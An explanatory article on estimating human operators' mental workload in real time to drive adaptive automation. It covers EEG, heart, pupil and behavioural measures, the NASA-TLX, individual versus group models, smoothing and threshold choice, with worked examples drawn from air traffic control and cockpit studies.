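# Real-time estimates of operator workload as a control input: group models, individual differences and misestimation

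## What is mental workload, and why let it steer a machine?

Mental workload is the extent to which the demands of a task use up a particular person's mental capacity at a given time. Engineers and psychologists study it mainly in operators, the people who run or supervise a system. Pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and drone supervisors are all operators. Some automated systems now estimate an operator's workload during the task from signals such as brain activity, heartbeat, pupil size and behaviour, and take over or simplify part of the task when the estimate is high. Automation whose share of the task changes during operation is called adaptive automation.

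*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò and colleagues, 2016) describes one such system, which ran on an air traffic control simulator in Toulouse. The system recorded the electrical activity of the brain (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) from twelve student controllers near the end of their three years' training. Software turned the signal into a workload index, averaged it over 30 seconds and compared it with a threshold that differed from student to student. Below the threshold, the radar screen showed every aircraft. Above it, the screen showed only aircraft that were in the student's sector or due to cross it, suppressed all but the critical alarms, and highlighted the label of whichever aircraft was calling on the radio. The display switched automatically in both directions as the index crossed the threshold. This arrangement is a closed loop because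 the estimate changes the automation, which in turn changes the workload that the system estimates next.

### Taskload, workload and performance

The Toulouse system could have counted aircraft, which is far easier than reading an EEG, but that would have measured taskload. Taskload is the demand that a task places on whoever performs it, and it is the same for a veteran and a beginner in the same seat. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), defined workload as the cost to a human operator of reaching a particular level of performance. They distinguished between the load that a designer means to impose, what the operator and the machine achieve, and what the operator experiences. The ergonomics standard ISO 10075-1 makes a similar division under other names. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*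 explains that the standard uses "mental stress" as a neutral term for everything that acts on a person's mind from outside, including taskload, and "mental strain" for the immediate effect on that individual.

Suppose two air traffic controllers each have twelve aircraft on the screen, and both hand over every one safely and on time. One has worked the sector for ten years and recognises a developing conflict at a glance. The other qualified last month and has to work each conflict out. Their taskload and performance are equal, but the newcomer has almost no mental capacity to spare.

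Several of the definitions that Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected put this as a proportion. If *R* stands for the mental resources that a person needs for the task and *C* for the resources that the person has, then

$$W = \frac{R}{C}$$

If the veteran needs 50 units out of 100 and the newcomer needs 90, their workloads are 0.5 and 0.9, and both can do the job because the ratio is below 1. If heavier traffic then raises what each of them needs by a fifth, the veteran goes to 0.6 and the newcomer to 1.08. Their performance differs only at this point. The units are invented because, as Hart and Staveland pointed out, workload has no physical unit, no clear zero and no clear upper limit. The ratio still shows why performance is a poor guide to workload over much of its range. Researchers sometimes address this by adding a secondary task, such as pressing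 a key at an occasional tone. A slower response to the tone can reveal a shortage of spare capacity while performance on the main task still looks perfect.

The newcomer keeps up by trying harder. The psychologist Robert Hockey modelled this compensatory effort with two levels of control. As *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes the model, an automatic level runs well-learned tasks with little effort. When an "effort monitor" detects demands beyond what that level can handle, a supervisory level can mobilise extra effort to protect the main task. This protection is temporary because effort is limited, and meanwhile "latent decrements" may appear elsewhere, as the operator neglects peripheral tasks or falls back on rules of thumb for anything but the main job. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* adds that the person's comfort and mood suffer. A system that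 monitored only the main task would therefore detect no problem until the effort ran out.

### Too much and too little

Overload is workload so high that performance is at risk, and underload is workload low enough to have the same effect. It is not obvious why having little to do should make performance worse. One proposal in the survey by Longo and colleagues, malleable attentional resource theory, is that attentional capacity varies with demand. In the ratio above, *C* would shrink during a quiet spell, leaving the operator with less attentional capacity than usual in a sudden emergency.

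In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) found that long stretches of highly automated work lowered the vigilance of 14 professional controllers. Adaptive automation countered the decline by keeping them more involved in the task. The aid in the Toulouse study did the opposite, removing things from the controller's view.

Low taskload does not always mean low workload. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, noted that people can find it extremely taxing to watch a screen for a signal that hardly ever comes, and she attributed this to boredom. If a machine responded to such a person's high workload estimate by taking over still more of the task, it would probably make matters worse.

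### A quantity without an agreed definition

No definition of mental workload is universally accepted. Longo and colleagues tabulated 68 and then proposed their own. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Xie and Salvendy's earlier verdict that "nobody seems to know what mental workload is", and sorts definitions by whether they locate the load in the task, the operator's effort, the resulting performance, or some interaction of these.

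Different ways of measuring workload often disagree. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) compared people's workload ratings with their scores on ten measures of performance, all from tasks that tax attention, in samples of 101 to 342 people. People who reported higher workload performed reliably worse on only four of the ten. Some of this gap is to be expected, because people can compensate for higher workload by making more effort. But Matthews and colleagues also found that ratings and bodily measures often disagree, and they doubt that all these measures reflect a single quantity. An engineer who builds a "workload estimator" for adaptive automation therefore has to choose what it should reproduce, and an estimator that tracks taskload well may track the operator's own experience badly.

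The usual measure of that experience is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at the US space agency. The operator rates six things after the task, or during it: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure (the scale's term is "temporal demand"), effort, frustration and performance. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so that a high number always means more load. The operator also goes through every possible pair of the six and picks the one that matters more to his or her own idea of workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times that a person picks an item becomes its weight, so that with ratings $r_i$ from 0 to 100 and weights $w_i$ the overall score is

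$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

The weights can make a large difference to the score. Suppose two people both give 80 for mental demand, 70 for time pressure, 60 for effort, 30 for frustration, 20 for performance and 10 for physical demand. If the first person ranks the items in that order of importance, with weights from 5 down to 0, the score is about 63. If the second cares most about frustration (5), then performance (4), effort (3), time pressure (2) and mental demand (1), the score is 42. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here would be 45 for both. Hart found 29 studies that compared the plain version with the original. The plain version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that researchers can seemingly use either.

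Two of Hart's other observations matter for machines that act on workload. She and Staveland had reported that people disagree widely about the absolute rating a task deserves but agree quite well on which tasks are harder than others. And in 2006 Hart thought the field was still a long way from a useful "redline", the point on the scale at which workload becomes too high. An automated trigger needs some such line. The Toulouse software set each student's threshold at the value that best separated an easy practice run from a hard one. An index above that threshold meant that the student's brain activity was more like that in the hard run than in the easy one, but not necessarily that the student was close to failing.

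### Two laboratory tasks

Much of the evidence on workload estimation comes from two artificial tasks, because they let an experimenter set the taskload exactly. One of them, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), simulates the kind of work an aircraft crew does on a computer. NASA published it in 1992, and *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research* stresses that non-pilots can take part. Participants must watch gauges and lights for faults, answer radio messages, keep a drifting target centred with a joystick, and switch pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level, all at once. The experimenter raises the taskload by making events more frequent. The version used in *One size does not fit all* (Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge, 2025) has ten levels, with 25 monitoring events at the lowest and 70 at the highest.

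The n-back task is much simpler in design. Letters or other items appear one after another, and the participant has to say whether the current one matches the one *n* places earlier. This is easy when *n* is 1, but when *n* is 3 the participant must hold the last three items in mind and update them at every step, which most people find hard. The task loads little besides working memory, so it allows clean experiments but is very different from work in a control room. In both tasks the experimenter sets the taskload but has to infer the workload, which can differ between two participants at the same taskload.

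### From fixed to adaptive automation

The idea of automation that switches on and off is older than the sensors. It grew out of dissatisfaction with fixed automation, which always does the same share of the work. Fixed automation brought clear benefits, but research in the early 1990s, summarised by Aricò and colleagues, also found operators who monitored poorly, lost track of the situation, trusted the machine too readily and let their manual skills decay. Such operators are poorly prepared to take over when the automation fails.

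Aricò and colleagues credit the concept to a 1976 paper by the engineer William Rouse. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, begins with two later works. Chu and Rouse (1979) examined how responsibility for decisions might shift between human and computer, and Rouse (1988) proposed aid that adapts as circumstances change. According to Vogl, the lasting difficulty was deciding when to provide support and when to withdraw it without leaving the operator unready to take back control.

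A designer can tie the aid to events, such as a set number of aircraft, but this assumes that the event overloads every operator. Waiting until performance slips avoids that assumption, but the aid then acts late, for the reason Hockey's model gives. Byrne and Parasuraman (1996) found bodily signals attractive because a machine can record them continuously without the operator doing anything extra. But they warned that using the signals to regulate automation might take "years of effort and considerable maturation in technology". Twenty years later, Aricò and colleagues thought the technology had matured enough. Vogl remains more reserved. A change in an operator's heartbeat or EEG may reflect workload, but it may also reflect stress, fatigue, surprise or a loose electrode. Even a correct estimate of high workload does not establish that taking a task away from the operator will help.

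### One model for everybody, or one for each operator

Differences between people create a further difficulty, because an estimator has to learn from somebody's data what high workload looks like. A group model takes its parameters from the pooled data of many people and applies them unchanged to each operator. An individual model takes its features, parameters or threshold from the operator's own data, usually recorded in a calibration session under known low and high taskload. The Toulouse system used an individual model, and each student worked through two three-minute traffic samples before the main experiment to calibrate it.

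A group model is ready as soon as the operator sits down, but it can misjudge people who differ from the group. Suppose a model has learned from a hundred people that a heart rate above 85 beats a minute goes with heavy load. An operator with a resting heart rate of 88 will get help all day. Another, whose heart rate goes from 55 to 75 as the traffic builds up, will never get any, although the rise is clear when compared with the resting rate. The first operator's problem is false activations, aid given when the operator is not overloaded, which can itself do harm, and the second's is missed activations, aid withheld when it is needed. Real estimators make less crude mistakes because they combine many signals and usually correct for resting levels, but people may also differ in which signals respond to load at all.

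Vogl and colleagues recorded heart and pupil signals from three people over many sessions of the MATB, between 6.8 and 10.8 hours for each person. Individual models were on average 13% more accurate than models built on the three people's combined data. Three participants, some of them members of the research team, are too few to establish the size of the gap for operators in general. Vogl and colleagues recommend individual models only for fields that can justify the extra time and expense. Whether they are justified in a given control room or cockpit depends on how badly a group model errs on a person whose data it wasn't trained on, and on how those errors affect the operator and the task.

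## What do bodily and behavioural signals reveal about workload?

A workload estimator, whether it uses a group model or an individual one, needs signals that are sensitive, meaning they change when workload changes, and specific, meaning little else changes them. Heart rate is fairly sensitive because it usually rises when a task gets harder, but it is not very specific because it also rises when the operator stands up or is frightened.

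*Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) surveyed 25 experiments and 12 earlier reviews and found no signal that was both highly specific and easy to use in the field. Brain measures are closest to mental processing but are hard to record on a moving person. Heart and skin sensors are easy to wear, but they respond to bodily arousal of any kind.

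### Brain activity

EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined electrical activity of large groups of brain cells. Software splits the recording into frequency bands and measures the strength, or power, of each. Theta power (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) over the front of the head rises when a person must hold more in working memory or control attention more tightly. Alpha power (about 8 to 12 cycles a second) usually falls as a brain region becomes more engaged, and workload researchers often measure it over the parietal area, towards the back of the head.

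Frontal theta has stronger support than alpha as a signal of workload. A meta-analysis that Alsanousi and Prabhu cite estimated the effect of load on theta power at 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.95). If readings under low and high load formed two equally wide bell curves that far apart, a random high-load reading would exceed a random low-load one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless signal. A single reading is therefore weak evidence, so estimators average many of them. The effect on alpha is smaller and more variable, and fatigue during long sessions also changes alpha.

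The electrical activity reaches the electrodes almost at once, so most of the delay comes from averaging, which took 30 seconds in the Toulouse system. Movement and muscle tension are a bigger problem because they produce voltages in the same frequency bands as this activity. Filters can remove much of this contamination, but a filter that is too strong also removes some of the response to workload.

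Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood oxygen. Small lamps on the forehead shine near-infrared light into the head, and detectors a few centimetres away measure how much comes back. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs this light differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. When part of the brain works harder, it receives more fresh blood than it needs, so oxygenated haemoglobin rises and deoxygenated haemoglobin falls. This change takes roughly five seconds to peak. Head movement, blood flow in the scalp and thick hair under the sensors can distort the measurement.

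At very high workload, the fNIRS response may shrink again, possibly because the person tires or gives up. A moderate reading could then mean either moderate load or severe overload. Adaptive automation that gave aid only above a threshold might therefore withdraw it just when the operator could no longer cope.

### Heart, breathing and skin

Two branches of the nervous system regulate the heart. The sympathetic branch speeds it up, and the parasympathetic branch slows it down and varies the gap between beats from one moment to the next. Mental load usually strengthens the sympathetic influence and weakens the parasympathetic one, so the heart beats faster and more evenly. Researchers often measure the evenness with an index called RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For *n* successive gaps between beats, $t_1$ to $t_n$,

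$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(t_{i+1}-t_i)^2}$$

Suppose the gaps between an operator's heartbeats during a quiet spell are 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. The heart rate is about 73 beats a minute, and RMSSD, a measure of how much successive gaps differ, is about 54 milliseconds. If the gaps under load are 700, 710, 695 and 705 milliseconds, the heart rate rises to about 85 and RMSSD falls to 12. A stable RMSSD value needs a much longer recording than these four gaps. Heart rate can change within a few seconds.

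RMSSD, a measure of heart-rate variability, is an inconsistent indicator of workload. In a driving simulation with 892 people, described by Alsanousi and Prabhu, it fell under load, but plain heart rate separated the load conditions better. In a study of assembly work with 27 usable recordings, RMSSD was unrelated to either rated workload or performance, perhaps because the task was too short. Exercise, heat, emotion and breathing also change the heartbeat. In military aircrews, low oxygen added to the strain of a demanding task.

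Even so, 16 of the 25 experiments in the review used heart measures, more than any other kind. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (2025), which covers studies in real or realistic workplaces, also favours them, describing them as relatively cheap and unobtrusive, and as robust when combined with questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX.

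People tend to breathe faster and sigh more often as a task gets harder. At 15 breaths a minute, each breath takes four seconds, so measuring a reliable rate takes several times that long. Talking disrupts the pattern completely, which is a serious drawback when monitoring air traffic controllers.

Skin conductance rises when the sympathetic nervous system activates the sweat glands, usually one to three seconds after the trigger. Heat, exertion and emotion can trigger this response, as can workload. Alsanousi and Prabhu conclude that skin conductance is useful only as a supplement to other signals.

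### The eyes

The pupil widens with mental effort, usually within about a second. A meta-analysis of educational tasks found that pupils were 0.72 standard deviations wider under hard conditions, an effect about as large as that of load on theta power. But the pupil responds mainly to light. Changes in brightness can alter its diameter by several millimetres, whereas mental effort seldom adds more than about half a millimetre. In a closed loop, the aid itself can change the brightness. The Toulouse aid, for example, removed aircraft from the screen. If pupil size had triggered it, the new display could have altered the next workload estimate even if the controller's workload had stayed the same.

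Where people look, and for how long, depends heavily on the task. Shao, Jiang and Li (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of real-time workloads for ramp controller*, list earlier studies in which gaze duration rose with workload and others in which it fell. Both results are plausible, because an operator may stare longer at one difficult aircraft or glance more quickly at each of many. Blinking is similarly ambiguous, since people blink less during visually demanding work but more as they tire.

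### Eight kinds of measurement in one cockpit

Comparing signals across studies is hard because the tasks and the people differ. Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, avoided this problem by recording eight kinds of measurement at once from 14 airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots did an n-back task, with *n* from 0 to 3, using headings they had to set, which were announced about every 22 seconds. They also corrected the aircraft's altitude whenever it drifted by more than 40 feet. Each pilot flew two five-minute blocks at each level of *n*.

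The four levels form six pairs. For each measure, the table shows the number of pairs in which it differed reliably between the two levels, and its average change from the easiest level to the hardest.

| Measure | Pairs told apart, out of 6 | Change from 0-back to 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own workload rating | 6 | up from 1.2 to 4.0 |
| Deoxygenated haemoglobin, left side | 5 | down |
| Heart rate | 4 | up 8 beats a minute |
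| Theta power, front midline | 3 | up about 20% |
| Accuracy in setting headings | 3 | down 27 percentage points |
| Breathing rate | 1 | up 1 breath a minute, not reliable |
| Parietal alpha power | 0 | no reliable change |
| RMSSD | 0 | no reliable change |
| Gaze times and shifts between displays | 0 | no reliable change |

Accuracy did not fall until the hardest level, although the pilots had rated each level as harder than the one before. Heart rate and theta power both rose before accuracy fell, which is the main reason for measuring them. But neither could reliably separate the two hardest levels, the distinction an adaptive system would most need to make. Hamann and colleagues suggest that alpha failed because the pilots kept switching between two tasks. Switching is a normal part of flying, so they doubt that alpha is much use in a cockpit. The gaze result may mean only that the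 pilots needed the same few displays at every level.

These are averages over 14 people and ten minutes of flying per level. A live system has to judge one pilot from much less data, so its errors will be larger than the table suggests. The pilots also reported high workload at most, so some of the measures that failed here might still respond to real overload.

### Speech and behaviour

Speech and control inputs can be measured without sensors on the body. Under load, people tend to speak louder, faster and at a higher pitch. Stress can have the same effects, and people also raise their voices in a noisy room. A system can analyse speech only while the operator is talking, so it gets no reading from a controller who falls silent under pressure.

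Behavioural signals include how fast operators respond, how often they check a display, and how large their joystick corrections are. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (Boehm, Matzke and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such signals could predict a person's spare capacity a few seconds ahead. Forty-six people each spent two one-hour sessions keeping 3, 5 or 7 simulated drones in the air. Each drone lost 5% of a full tank every second, and participants could refuel it only when it was below 25%. They had to hold the mouse pointer over a drone to see its fuel level.

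Throughout the session, a small motor on each participant's shoulder buzzed every 3 to 5 seconds, and the participant pressed a foot pedal in response. This secondary task follows an international standard for measuring workload in drivers. Participants responded more slowly and missed more buzzes when they had more drones to manage.

Boehm and colleagues fitted their models to some participants and tested them on others. Knowing that an event such as a refuelling had just happened helped only a little. Three more detailed cues predicted response times better. Two were counts over the previous three seconds, one of well-timed fuel checks and one of premature attempts to refuel. The third was an average fuel level that gave extra weight to drones that were nearly empty. For *K* drones with fuel levels $f_k$ it was

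$$F = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k^{1/4}\right)^{4}$$

Three drones at 50% each give *F* = 50. Three drones at 5%, 60% and 85% have the same ordinary average, but *F* is only about 35 because one of them is about to crash.

By the study's figures, a fall of one standard deviation in *F* slowed the next response by about 40 milliseconds on the first day and 60 on the second, while adding two drones slowed it by about 45. Spare capacity can therefore change as much within seconds as it does between an easier and a harder version of the task, and a system that averages over 30 seconds will miss many of these changes.

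None of the cues helped to predict missed responses. The method also ranked models against one another, so it shows which cues help but not how accurate an estimate they would give. Practice and fatigue also affected response times. Participants were about 4 to 5% faster on the second day, then slowed down as that session went on. They may also have given the buzzer a lower priority at busy moments. But the buzzer is needed only while the model is being built. After that, the system could work from the task's records, although another task would need its own equivalent of fuel level.

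Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) at the University of Colorado made the secondary task part of the job in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*. Fifteen people each flew 12 simulated approaches to a space station and, when they had time to spare, pressed a button to acknowledge a coloured light. The longer the light stayed on, the higher their workload probably was. After each approach, the participants rated their workload on a ten-point scale.

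For people whose data the model had not seen, the light alone predicted the rating to within one point in 56% of trials. Adding information about the task, including its difficulty setting, the joystick inputs and the tracking error, raised this to 71%. Adding the person's background, such as hours of sleep and experience with video games, raised it to 75%. However, a margin of one point either way covers up to three of the ten possible ratings, and the best of these models was exactly right in only 37% of trials. Fifteen people is also a very small sample for learning how sleep or gaming experience affects workload ratings. The gain from task information is easier to trust, and a system can usually get that information without asking the operator.

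### Why the measures disagree

Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews sort the possible results into three kinds, outlined in a 2019 paper by Matthews and colleagues. In an association, measures change together as expected, as when ratings and heart rate both rose between the 1-back and 2-back levels in the A320 simulator. In an insensitivity, one measure stays flat while the taskload changes, as parietal alpha did. In a dissociation, measures contradict each other, for instance when the task gets harder and ratings rise but a bodily measure moves in the direction that normally indicates lower workload.

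Measures of workload do not always change together. Matthews and colleagues describe four simulation studies, in settings that included nuclear plant control and the operation of unmanned vehicles. Harder conditions raised rated workload and at least one bodily measure every time, but the bodily responses differed between tasks. Heart rate variability fell with load in some cases and rose in others, and fast EEG activity in the beta band (about 13 to 30 cycles a second) was just as inconsistent. An estimator that learned the direction of change in one task could therefore mistake higher workload for lower workload in another.

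*The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) reports the largest direct test of whether the measures reflect a common underlying factor. In the experiment, 150 people operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in four scenarios, looking for threats, changes in the scene, or both at once. The researchers recorded EEG, heartbeat, eye movements, fNIRS and the speed of blood flow to the brain, and collected workload ratings.

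Several measures responded to the differences between scenarios, and each was reliable. If they all reflected one underlying quantity, people who scored high on one should also have tended to score high on the others. Statistical analysis found no general workload factor. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues had already reported in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (2014) that each factor they found belonged to a single bodily system.

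Measures can all respond to load and yet be unrelated to one another. Suppose load raises only the heart rate in half of the operators and widens only the pupil in the other half. Both averages go up, so both measures look sensitive, but a rise in one does not imply a rise in the other in the same person. The 2015 paper therefore warns practitioners to combine measures carefully, especially for an individual operator.

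The signals may still be useful for tracking one person over time. People differ in their resting heart rate and in how they use a rating scale, and these differences can hide a relationship that exists within each person. The 2019 paper acknowledges that agreement may be better within individuals. In the 2015 study, when the researchers examined each person's change from low to high workload, heart rate variability and frontal blood oxygen were related, and they interpreted this shared component as effort. Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since a rating covers several minutes while pupil size reflects the last second or two.

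### When sensors agree for the wrong reason

Most experiments test sensitivity by comparing an easy condition with a hard one and keeping everything else as constant as possible. Specificity is harder to establish. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* (2026) reports on 72 US Air Force clinicians who treated simulated patients in flight. Heart rate variability and body movement both differed clearly between rest and work, but only RMSSD, adjusted for each person's resting level, tracked the clinicians' own ratings of mental demand and time pressure. Comparing only rest with work would have made all the measures look like good indicators of mental workload, even though some of the change probably came from moving around.

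Adding sensors helps only if they are wrong at different times. Vogl warns that several signals may change together because they share a disturbance or all respond to general arousal, and that an estimator's confidence may then be unjustified. Suppose a heart sensor and a breathing sensor each wrongly indicate overload in 10% of quiet minutes, and the system gives aid only when both indicate overload. If the errors are unrelated, the system will give unnecessary aid in 1% of quiet minutes. But talking on the radio changes breathing, which affects the heartbeat. If radio calls cause all the errors in both sensors, the rate stays at 10%, the same as with one sensor.

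Alsanousi and Prabhu therefore advise designers to pair signals that have different weaknesses. For training settings with steady lighting and limited movement, they suggest pairs such as heart measures and pupil size. This pair gives some protection against changes in light, which do not affect the heart, and against body movement, which affects the pupil less. It gives little protection against fear or surprise, which raise the heart rate and widen the pupil. A record of the task itself, such as the fuel levels in the drone experiment, does not share that weakness, because an operator's fear does not itself change the fuel levels.

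## How are the signals turned into a running estimate?

Most workload estimators clean the recording, cut it into short windows, compute features from each window, put the features on a common scale, combine them into a score, smooth the score and compare it with a threshold, in that order. The Toulouse air traffic system did nearly all of this with EEG alone, and *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* gives enough detail to follow the data from the electrodes to the radar screen.

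### From voltages to features

The Toulouse system took 256 readings a second from each of nine electrodes. A filter first removed frequencies below 1 or above 30 cycles a second. Blinks had to be removed separately because they produce large, slow voltages that overlap with the theta band. An electrode on the forehead picks up blinks strongly, so the software used its signal as a template. When the software detected a blink, it subtracted a scaled copy of the template from the other electrodes' signals.

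The software then cut the signal into two-second windows, starting a new one every eighth of a second, so each window shared 94% of its data with the next. It discarded any window where the voltage went beyond ±100 microvolts, drifted too steeply, or jumped by more than 25 microvolts between readings. Controllers talk and move as they work, so a rule like this leaves gaps, and the designer must decide what the automation does during them. From each remaining window, the software computed the theta power at the front of the head and the alpha power further back.

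Other designs start with many more features. Zhang, Yin and Wang (2017), in *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, recorded seven men controlling the air supply of a simulated space capsule. For each time window, they measured heart rate and the power in five frequency bands at 11 electrodes, which gave 56 features. The windows did not overlap, and each lasted ten seconds because shorter ones would not have measured power reliably.

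Heart rate and theta power have different units, so Zhang and colleagues standardised each feature. They subtracted its mean and divided by its standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

They took both figures from the whole session, which is possible only after it has ended. A live system has to take them from an earlier recording, such as a calibration session. If the operator's resting heart rate has risen since then, perhaps because of coffee, every standardised value will be too high.

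### From features to a score

The simplest way to combine the features is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. For features $f_i(t)$ at time *t*, weights $w_i$ and a constant *b*, the score is

$$y(t) = \sum_i w_i f_i(t) + b$$

The Toulouse software found the weights by comparing each student's easy and hard practice runs. It began with the feature that best separated the two runs, added others one at a time if they reliably improved the separation, and dropped any that became redundant. It stopped when further features made little difference. With enough features, a model can separate almost any two short recordings by accidental differences that will not recur, which is called overfitting.

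Suppose a model uses only standardised theta and alpha power, with weights of 0.3 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.5. The alpha weight is negative because alpha power usually falls under load. In the first window, theta is one standard deviation above its mean and alpha is one below, so the score is

$$y = 0.3 \times 1 + (-0.2) \times (-1) + 0.5 = 1.0$$

In the second window, theta is half a standard deviation below its mean and alpha is half above, which gives 0.25. If the next three scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5, the aid would switch on, off, on and off again within ten seconds. To prevent this, the system averages the latest scores. If *n* seconds contain *N* scores, numbered in order of time, the smoothed index is

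$$W(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} y(t-k)$$

The average of the five scores is 0.63, so the aid stays on.

### Steadiness and delay

Averaging makes the index steadier but slower to respond. If the errors in separate windows are unrelated, averaging *N* windows divides the typical error by $\sqrt{N}$. But when the true score jumps from well below the threshold to equally far above it, the average takes about half the averaging period to cross the threshold.

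Suppose an operator's true score is 0.4, the threshold is 0.5, and the error in a single two-second window follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Averaging time | Chance that the index is wrongly above 0.5 | Delay after a sudden jump from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 37% | about 1 second |
| 10 seconds | 23% | about 5 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 10% | about 15 seconds |

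The aid also stays on for about as long after the load has dropped. Overlapping windows do little to improve this trade-off. In the Toulouse system, a 30-second average contained up to 240 scores, but they covered only as much data as 15 non-overlapping windows. The team chose 30 seconds with controllers and human factors experts, as a compromise between following changes in workload and keeping the display from switching too often.

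Measured accuracy also depends on the length of time each estimate covers. Durkee, Geyer and colleagues (2013), in *Real-Time Workload Assessment as a Foundation for Human Performance Augmentation*, built a model that estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100 while ten people worked on the MATB. Its output distinguished low from high workload with 82.7% accuracy when averaged over five-minute trials, but 75.7% when taken every five seconds. In *Mental workload during n-back task*, an fNIRS experiment, accuracy improved as the windows lengthened from 5 to 25 seconds and became erratic beyond that. Longer windows also left fewer training examples, 10 instead of 80, so 25 seconds may not be the best length for a system with more data.

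Smoothing cannot correct an error that persists. In *In-Ear EEG Based Attention State Classification Using Echo State Network*, averaging over windows of up to six seconds raised an attention classifier's accuracy with in-ear electrodes by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points. With scalp electrodes, the change ranged from a gain of 1 point to a slight loss.

### Choosing the threshold

With a lower threshold, more high-load windows score above it, but so do more low-load windows. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate (TPR), the share of high-load windows that score above the threshold, against the false positive rate (FPR), the share of low-load windows that do, for every possible threshold. A perfect threshold would have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, which is the top left corner of the plot.

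The Toulouse software chose the threshold whose point on the curve was closest to that corner. The distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\text{FPR}^2 + (1-\text{TPR})^2}$$

With invented rates for three thresholds, the choice would be 0.5:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Distance from the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The area under the whole curve measures how well the scores separate high-load from low-load windows across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen high-load window scores higher than a randomly chosen low-load one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

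The Toulouse team drew the curve by dividing each student's practice data into ten parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other nine. Average accuracy was 75%. Each student had only one easy run and one hard run, so anything else that changed between the runs, such as an electrode's contact with the skin, could have helped the model tell them apart.

The minimum-distance rule also does not account for how often overload occurs. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 10 minutes out of 100. With the threshold at 0.5, the aid would be on for 8 of the 10 overloaded minutes and about 23 of the other 90, so nearly three-quarters of its running time would be unneeded. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut false activation to 4 or 5 minutes, but the aid would then miss half of the overload.

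### What the labels teach the model

All these rates depend on which windows are labelled as high load. A label is the value an estimator is trained to reproduce. The Toulouse model's labels were the taskload setting, easy or hard. Such labels take no extra work to collect and apply to every second of the recording. But McKendrick, Feest and colleagues (2019), in *Theories and Methods for Labeling Cognitive Workload*, object that a model trained on them learns to recognise taskload, not workload.

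Retrospective ratings reflect the operator's own experience, but they depend on memory and give one number for several minutes of work. In the MATB experiment, NASA-TLX ratings correlated at only 0.67 with the set difficulty, so the choice between the two matters. Durkee and colleagues wanted an estimate every five seconds, so they added artificial variation to each rating based on what was happening in the task. The resulting labels, averaged over each trial, matched the original ratings almost perfectly. This does not show that the variation within a trial was right, and the team acknowledged that it could not check this by asking people for a rating every five seconds.

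More frequent ratings reduce this problem. For *GazeMind* (2026), an estimator for smart glasses, 152 people rated their workload aloud every 15 to 30 seconds while they solved problems, played a game or did an n-back task. Few operators could do that at work, but a model needs the ratings only during training.

Performance can provide a label every few seconds without interrupting anyone. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues made it a major part of their labels, measuring how well each participant kept the capsule's air within limits. But extra effort can keep performance steady under high workload, so a model trained on performance may detect the workload only when that effort fails.

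McKendrick and colleagues tried to combine taskload with each person's capacity. Thirty-three people had to remember between 1 and 10 rules for finding and responding to targets while fNIRS recorded their brain activity. A Rasch model, a method from educational testing, estimated each person's ability *a* and each level's difficulty *d* on the same scale. In its basic form, the chance of success is

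$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Under the Rasch model, someone whose ability is 2 units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and someone 2 units below it succeeds 12% of the time. The same difficulty level can therefore have different labels for different people. Models trained on these labels had larger areas under the ROC curve than models trained on the set difficulty. The labels were thus easier to predict from fNIRS, but they were not necessarily a truer measure of workload.

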